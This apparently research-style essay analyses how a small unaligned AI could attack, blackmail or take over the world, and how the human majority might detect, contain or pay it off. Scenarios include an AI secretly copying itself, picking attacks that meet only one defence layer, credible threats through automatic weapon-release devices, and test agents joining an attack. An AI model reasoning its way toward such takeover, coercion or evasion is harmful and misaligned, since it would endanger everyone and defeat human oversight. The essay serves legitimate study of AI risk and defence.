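These limits give more protection to an AI that is getting rich than to one that is preparing a massacre. Investment and persuasion can be entirely legal, so the small holder might reach 10% of the world's resources before the police had any grounds to act. Building a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere, so the police could intervene as soon as they knew about it, but they might have little time left by then.

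The law also helps defenders. otto.barten and Martin note that defenders may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, which a fugitive AI would have to obtain by deception. A developer that had lost control of its AI would probably agree to a shutdown. An owner who refuses is the harder legal case, whether the owner refuses because the AI seems harmless or because they want it to take over.

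Their essay also argues that if an attacker can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then the strength of the defence in every other field makes no difference. They call this the single domain theorem, and it is true almost by definition. The open question is whether such a field exists, and they think an extremely deadly biological weapon might provide one.

They recommend defence in several layers, like the three that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe. In their invented example, an AI called LogiCore-7 passes every alignment test and starts secretly copying itself. Network monitoring detects unusual traffic and computer use, and people isolate the AI before it can do much. But extra layers help only if an attack has to get past them. A capable attacker would look for an attack that met only one layer, and if that layer stopped 90% of attempts, the attack would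 succeed one time in ten.

Seth Herd, a commenter on the essay, thought such defences would work against AI of roughly human ability but would add only months or years of safety against a system that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. The 1% scenario is somewhat more hopeful because the majority has capable AI too.

### If the AI has already spread

RAND has also studied three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice after a rogue AI had copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an AI so dangerous that extreme collateral damage might be acceptable.

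One way to try to stop the AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them, and data centres may be among the better protected. Other nuclear-armed states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

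This option looks even worse against a small holder. If the AI owned 1% of the world's computers and those were spread among everyone else's, the pulses would disable about 99 of the majority's machines for each one of the AI's. The majority would give up most of its advantage to hurt an opponent that might have backups. Vermeer similarly warns that people would need their own power, computers and communications to fight whatever was left of the AI.

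Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread and coordinate. But the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. It would also interrupt essential services and separate the majority's own AI systems from each other.

The third option is to hunt the rogue AI with specialised AI, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin" or "hunter/killer AI". This would be the most precise of the three options and would make good use of the majority's greater computing power. It is also the most speculative, and the specialised AI might itself escape control.

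Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI that has spread everywhere, and that governments should plan together beforehand and put prevention first. He called the analysis preliminary, and it left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating networks, which he thought were probably critical to any strategy. A majority that found the small holder early could rely on these measures and do itself far less damage. His findings therefore apply mainly to late detection and are weaker evidence about the majority's overall chances.

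### Does the 99% act as one?

The majority's size helps it much more with finding the AI than with shutting it down. Only one member has to find the AI and tell the others, so detection is a best-shot task in Hirshleifer's sense. If 20 countries each had an independent 10% chance of noticing the AI, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. But if the AI had a copy in each of those countries and any surviving copy could start again, every country would have to succeed in shutting it down, which would make shutdown a weakest-link task. Even if each country had an independent 95% chance of cooperating and succeeding, the chance that all 20 did would be only 36%.

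Telling the others may be difficult too. A government that accused a rival's most successful company of harbouring an unaligned AI would have an obvious commercial motive, and the rival might refuse to let inspectors in. Sharing the evidence could also expose how the accuser's spies had obtained it. OpenAI took weeks to disclose an intrusion into a wiki, and governments will probably be no faster to share embarrassing or secret information unless they have agreed in advance to do so.

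Countries also differ in how well they can protect themselves. The small holder could put its data centres where officials are few or easy to bribe, and attack everyone else from there. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for inspectors and defences in poor ones. Having separate governments also helps, because an attacker that corrupts one does not gain control of the rest. This makes it easier to meet Buterin's precondition that local authorities run physical security and are not all under the attacker's control.

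A more serious problem arises if the majority's own AI systems are less independent than they appear. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes what Christiano considers the most likely route to catastrophe. By the time anything goes wrong in his scenario, AI already runs factories and data centres, writes most code, makes most trades and would fight any war. If the majority's systems shared a flaw, the small holder might turn many of them against their owners, or they might join it unprompted. The majority would then control less than the 99% of machines it owned on paper.

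The Hugging Face attack shows that many AI agents do not necessarily act as many independent guards. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately, yet about 58% of those that communicated took part in the attack, and the other 500 or so did not prevent it. The agents were working on similar tasks in the same test, so the attack is weak evidence about AI systems that serve different owners.

Safety measures can also spread a flaw. OpenAI suspected that the agent wrote the email scripts because of training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. If every developer copied a training method with such a side effect, models from competing companies could all fail in the same way.

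The majority could reduce its risk of losing everything by using AI of several different designs, but this would make a partial loss more likely. Suppose it uses a single design that has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the small holder can use to take control of it. The majority then has a 5% chance of losing everything. If it instead divides its resources equally among three designs, each with an independent 5% chance of such a flaw, the chance of losing everything falls to about 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to 14%. A small holder that began with 1% of the world's resources and captured one design would then control 34%.

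Diversity therefore protects well against a takeover that requires nearly every system to fail, but it can increase the danger where one failure is enough, for example if each design guards a different store of dangerous pathogens. The majority could reduce this danger by having systems of different designs check each other at the same store, so that a theft would require more than one to fail.

### Finding the attacker or protecting its targets

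To find a hidden AI, the majority would have to monitor many innocent people. Suppose the small holder operates through 1,000 of the world's companies, and a monitoring system checks 10 million. If the system catches 99% of the AI's companies and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 101,000 companies, of which only 990 belong to the AI, so investigators would have to examine roughly 100 companies to find each of the AI's. A second, independent check of the same quality would remove most of the false alarms, but both checks would probably use the same bank records and network traffic, which the AI could have falsified.

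Monitoring computing power would be less intrusive than monitoring people, because relatively few factories make the most advanced chips and governments could track where the chips go. This would work best against an AI that needed many of them, and less well against one that rented time on other people's computers or that everybody believed was aligned.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, compares several ways to make the world permanently safe from AI. One is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to enforce safety everywhere. A Leviathan would solve much of the majority's coordination problem, since it would not need 20 governments to agree. But a mistake in its design could leave the world with a bad regime that nobody could remove. An unaligned AI would also have a strong incentive to capture it, since it could then watch everyone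 and give orders to their machines.

The group also considers defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology. Air filters, software repairs and backup power don't require anyone to identify the attacker or read its messages. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that a world able to withstand a hostile superintelligence would also be protected from aligned AI in the hands of a criminal, a rogue state or a company that wanted to take over. Convergence Analysis sees two main difficulties with defensive acceleration: private companies may not profit from developing the right technologies, and it is hard to predict which inventions will help defenders more than attackers.

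Protection seems the better place to start, because it helps even if the majority never notices the AI or can't agree about it. But protection can't replace detection, because an attacker with unlimited time could keep looking for an unprotected target.

Better protection also makes detection more likely by forcing the attacker to prepare for longer. If the majority has a 5% chance each month of discovering the preparations, an attack that takes a year to prepare has a 46% chance of being discovered. If stronger defences meant the same attack took three years to prepare, the chance would rise to 84% without any additional surveillance.

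## Would an unaligned AI that could cause a catastrophe choose to?

An AI that could start a pandemic may have no reason to. Four motives could lead it to cause one or threaten to.

An unaligned AI might want destruction for its own sake, like the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Such an AI would gain nothing from peace, so it would wait only if it expected a better opportunity later. Few developers would train an AI to pursue this goal, though somebody might out of malice.

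An unaligned AI might accept destruction as a side effect of pursuing its goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, starts from an older argument that an AI with a harmless goal can still do great harm by collecting computing power and other resources to pursue it. This is a bigger worry with an AI that runs most of the economy. If an AI owned 1% of the world's industry and ran its factories carelessly, they would normally do a small share of the harm that careless factories everywhere would do, unless something escaped from one and spread by itself.

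An unaligned AI might attack because it wants to take over and people are in the way. Or it might only threaten an attack it would rather not carry out.

### When a gamble beats a small share

Suppose an AI cares only about the fraction of the world's resources it ends up with. If it stays peaceful, it gets a share *s*. If it attacks, it gets everything with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, so its expected share is *q*, and it attacks when *q* is greater than *s*. If *s* is 1%, a 2% chance of winning is enough. If *s* is 50%, it needs a better than 50% chance.

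A smaller share therefore lowers the chance of winning the AI needs for an attack to be worthwhile, because it has less to lose, but it also makes the AI less likely to win. In the lottery formula, if both sides put everything they have into the fight, an attacker with a share *s* wins with probability *s*. The two effects then cancel, and the AI gains nothing on average by attacking, whether it owns 1% of the world or 30%. To gain, it needs an advantage that raises its chance of winning above its share, such as surprise, a cheap weapon or an unprepared opponent. If the majority committed only a tenth of its resources, an AI with 1% would have a 9% chance of winning, and attacking would look very attractive.

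The 2% is the AI's chance of taking over, not of causing a catastrophe. An AI that attacked at those odds would fail 98% of the time, but many of those failures might come after a billion people had died. So the majority could be almost certain to win and still face a serious risk of catastrophe.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of aggression depends on how much an AI expects from cooperating compared with attacking. An AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. This is much less reassuring if cooperation would leave the AI with 1% of the world's resources than if it would leave the AI well off.

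The AI's choice depends on the share of resources it expects to end up with, which may differ from the share it has today. If it expects to grow peacefully to 10%, it should attack only if its chance of winning is better than 10%. If it expects people to find it and shut it down, it should accept a lower chance. With a 10% risk of discovery every year, it has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 years, so a 1% share today is worth only about 0.12% to it. Surveillance makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also leaves the AI with less to lose by trying.

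War also damages what the winner gets. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein supposes that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, so the AI attacks when *q*(1 − *d*) is greater than *s*. This hardly restrains an AI that starts with very little. Even if war destroyed half the resources, the chance of winning needed to justify an attack would rise only from 1% to 2%. And if the AI wants the distant stars that Christiano had in mind, ruining the Earth barely reduces what it would gain, provided that its machines survive.

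The AI's attitude to risk makes a larger difference. For a risk-averse AI, each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. The table shows how high the chance of winning must be before different AIs would attack. The risk-averse AI in the table values a share of resources at the square root of its size, which is one of many possible forms of risk aversion.

| Share from peace | Values resources in proportion | Same, but war destroys half | Risk-averse |
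|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 45% |

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes deliberately giving AI systems this kind of risk aversion, as an extra safeguard in case they turn out unaligned. An unaligned AI would then find rebellion unattractive if it had any significant chance of failing, and a modest payment would be enough to secure its cooperation. The proposal depends on developers getting the AI's attitude to risk right despite having got its goals wrong, which may be possible but isn't something to count on.

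Human leaders provide little guidance on whether an unaligned AI would take such a risk. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until the state is gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception, because they normally want to keep their territory and power. But an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would accept a 98% chance of losing everything if the average outcome were better than that of not gambling, even if it didn't like risk.

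### Fragility and recklessness

Christiano listed three asymmetries between humans and an unaligned AI that affect whether the AI would choose to cause a catastrophe: human fragility, recklessness and threats. He considered them less important than a failure to solve alignment.

A plague would be attractive to an unaligned AI because it could kill people without directly harming the AI. But an AI that wanted to take over and still needed people to supply electricity and make repairs would do better to wait until robots could do that work. An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't have that reason to wait.

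A small share of the world's resources encourages an agent to take risks that others would refuse, even if it has no wish to do harm. For example, an experiment might have a 40% chance of destroying everything and a 60% chance of doubling an AI's share from 1% to 2%. The AI's expected share rises to 1.2%, so it goes ahead. Everyone else's expected share falls from 99% to about 59%. Anyone who owns 1% of the world bears only 1% of the loss if everything is destroyed. This is true of a company as well as an AI, but the people who run a company would also lose their lives and their families.

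### Threats

The third asymmetry is that an AI with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received an even split. If either side can leave both with nothing, half each is a natural place for two bargainers to settle, regardless of what they owned before. The majority can't make the same threat because it already has nearly everything and would lose 99 times as much as the AI if it carried the threat out.

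The even split assumes that the majority bargains as a single player. If each of the 99 human groups could make the same threat and would carry it out, an even split among all 100 players would leave the AI with the 1% it started with. But few human groups would be willing to kill everyone, including themselves, over a larger share.

An AI could threaten to destroy the world unless people meet its demands. But if they refuse, it would lose its 1% and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so an AI that cares about its share should back down. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how somebody can make such a threat believable by giving up the ability to retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. An AI might build a device that releases a weapon automatically unless people meet its demands. It could also threaten actions that might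 get out of control, which is easier to believe than a threat of deliberate suicide. A small share makes the AI's threats more believable, because it would lose little by carrying them out.

If the majority cares only about its expected share, it should agree to an even split only if refusing carries more than a 49.5% chance of the world's destruction, because it would be giving up 49 of its 99 points. If the AI asked for five extra points instead, a 5% chance would be enough reason to agree. A clever blackmailer would therefore ask for much less than half. Most people would presumably give up more than this calculation implies, because they also care about staying alive.

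The AI would also have to prove that it had the weapon. Fearon describes a similar problem that Japan had before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining the plan could have ruined it. Demonstrating a hidden weapon would likewise help people find it.

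If the majority gives in, it may soon have to do so again, because the weapon still exists and other AIs have seen that threats work. Three successive demands for half of what the majority had left would reduce its 99% to about 12%. Fearon notes that governments sometimes fight damaging wars to avoid a reputation for giving in. Some people explain American intervention in Korea and Vietnam this way, and small nations such as Finland have fought losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate.

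The majority could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. An AI that makes threats only for gain would then have no reason to make them, but the policy would not deter an AI that was content to see the world destroyed. It would also be hard to maintain among many governments, any of which might secretly give in to protect its own people.

### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

Even without threats, both sides should prefer a bargain to a war. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 peacefully or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Each can expect $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, and war would cost that side *c*₁ and the other *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer any peaceful split that gives the first side between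 *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources has a 5% chance of winning everything. If it attacks, the majority can expect to keep 95% of the total, minus whatever the war destroys. If the majority instead gives the AI another 4% of the total, it also keeps 95%, and nothing is destroyed. The deal is better for the majority by the amount of damage it prevents. So explaining a war requires a reason why the two sides didn't make this deal, in addition to the AI's willingness to attack.

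Fearon finds two good explanations. The first is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. Talking doesn't necessarily help. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's leaders expected some bluster and discounted the warning. People might dismiss an AI's honest warning in the same way.

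Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually bad between humans and AI. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Each side may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100%. He limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power and says that much weaker systems would pose little risk. Even an AI with 1% of the world's resources, which this limit may seem to exclude, would need to make only a small mistake to attack. It would do so if it believed its chance of winning was 3% when the real chance was 0.3%.

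The second explanation is that one side can't trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other's promise. He shows that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. For example, suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning if it attacks by surprise and none if the majority moves first. If the combined losses would be less than 20% of what they were fighting over, at least one side would always be tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many real wars. It seems more plausible for a hidden AI, which can't open negotiations without revealing that it exists and losing the surprise its 20% chance depends on.

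Trust is also difficult when power is shifting. Goldstein worries mainly that AI will keep getting stronger, through more computing power, sudden jumps in ability or self-improvement. Humans would know that it could break today's bargain later, so they might attack while they still had the advantage. He cites Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor as an example. An off switch is hard to bargain over because agreeing to one would itself weaken the AI.

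An AI with a small share might instead be the side that is losing power. Suppose an attack by the AI would have a 5% chance of succeeding today, but this will fall to 0.5% in three years as people install air filters and repair their software. To stop it attacking now, the majority would have to promise it about 5% of the world's resources permanently. But the AI knows that in three years the majority could take most of this back at little risk. Goldstein's proposed cap on increases in AI capabilities would help with humanity's fear of an AI that is gaining power, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Building defences quickly, or before the AI learns of them, would shorten the period in which it was tempted to attack.

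A university lecture, *The Causes of War*, adds another cause, the cost of peace. Governments might find it cheaper to hunt an AI down once than to guard against it forever, and an AI might choose conflict over continuing to spend much of its income on staying hidden.

Goldstein also thinks that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often stopped at a shoreline or refrained from using nuclear weapons, because each expected the other to respect the same limit. Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. In Goldstein's illustration, each side scores 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it scores 0 and its opponent scores 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it expects the other to.

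An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could offer to spare if it spared theirs, and no disease can infect it. Its data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of the AI's computers. Either measure might work between roughly equal powers, but an AI outnumbered 99 to 1 would expect to lose a limited war, so it would have less reason to respect the limits.

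### Offering the AI a secure share

If attacking appeals to an unaligned AI because peace offers it so little, the majority could make peace more attractive. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they can trade and have something to lose, and perhaps a place in democratic politics. Others suggest paying unaligned AIs directly. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer, for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that whether an AI has feelings doesn't matter as long as it responds to incentives.

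Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary AI model that is secretly unaligned but never tries to take over. Its developers never learn of the problem, so in December 2028 they deploy a more capable successor without enough care, which eventually takes over. The post argues that the developers could have prevented this with a deal that paid the first model to reveal that it was unaligned and to do useful safety work.

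The main objection, which the post itself raises, is that a powerful AI whose wants grow with the amount on offer would ignore the payment and try to take over. In a summary of *Making deals with early schemers*, one of its authors replies that weaker AIs might not have other good options. An AI with 1% of the world's resources could accept the payment or try to take over, depending on its chances of success. If it had a 20% chance and valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would want 20% of all resources in exchange for not trying, while the risk-averse AI in the table would settle for 4%.

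A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* went further and called the case for such offers extremely strong, because some AIs may get little extra value from resources on the scale of the universe, and satisfying those AIs would take a tiny fraction of what people stand to gain. The same reader suggested varying the training data between generations of AI, so that an unaligned model couldn't rely on the next one to share its goals. A model that expected no help from its successors would have more reason to accept a deal.

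The form of payment matters as much as the amount, because the AI could spend its new resources on weapons. Suppose each unit of the AI's spending counts for twice as much in a fight as a unit of the majority's. If the AI holds a share *s* of all resources, its chance of winning is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), which is larger than *s* for any share below 100%. It has a 2% chance with a 1% share and an 18% chance with a 10% share. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would therefore still prefer to attack, however much it received. To prevent this, the majority would have to pay in something useless for fighting or delay payment until the AI was no longer dangerous.

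A delayed payment requires the AI to trust people, and it may have little reason to. *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, so an AI may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. An AI with its own data centres could check more easily, since it could read the law and confirm that the money had arrived. But it would also have to admit that it was unaligned, and people might then switch it off.

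*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees with earlier work, including *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, that people's inability to make credible promises is a key obstacle to such trades. It considers the problem more tractable than others do and recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, instead of promises about the distant future. These deals could suit an AI that wanted something modest, such as a particular computation. An AI that wanted a large share of the universe would still have to wait for most of its payment.

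Offers could also encourage threats if people gave more to AIs with better weapons. The majority could avoid this by offering the same published terms to every AI that came forward, dangerous or not, and giving nothing to those that made threats. An AI with a good chance of taking over might then find the terms too low, and one that wanted destruction for its own sake would have no interest in them.
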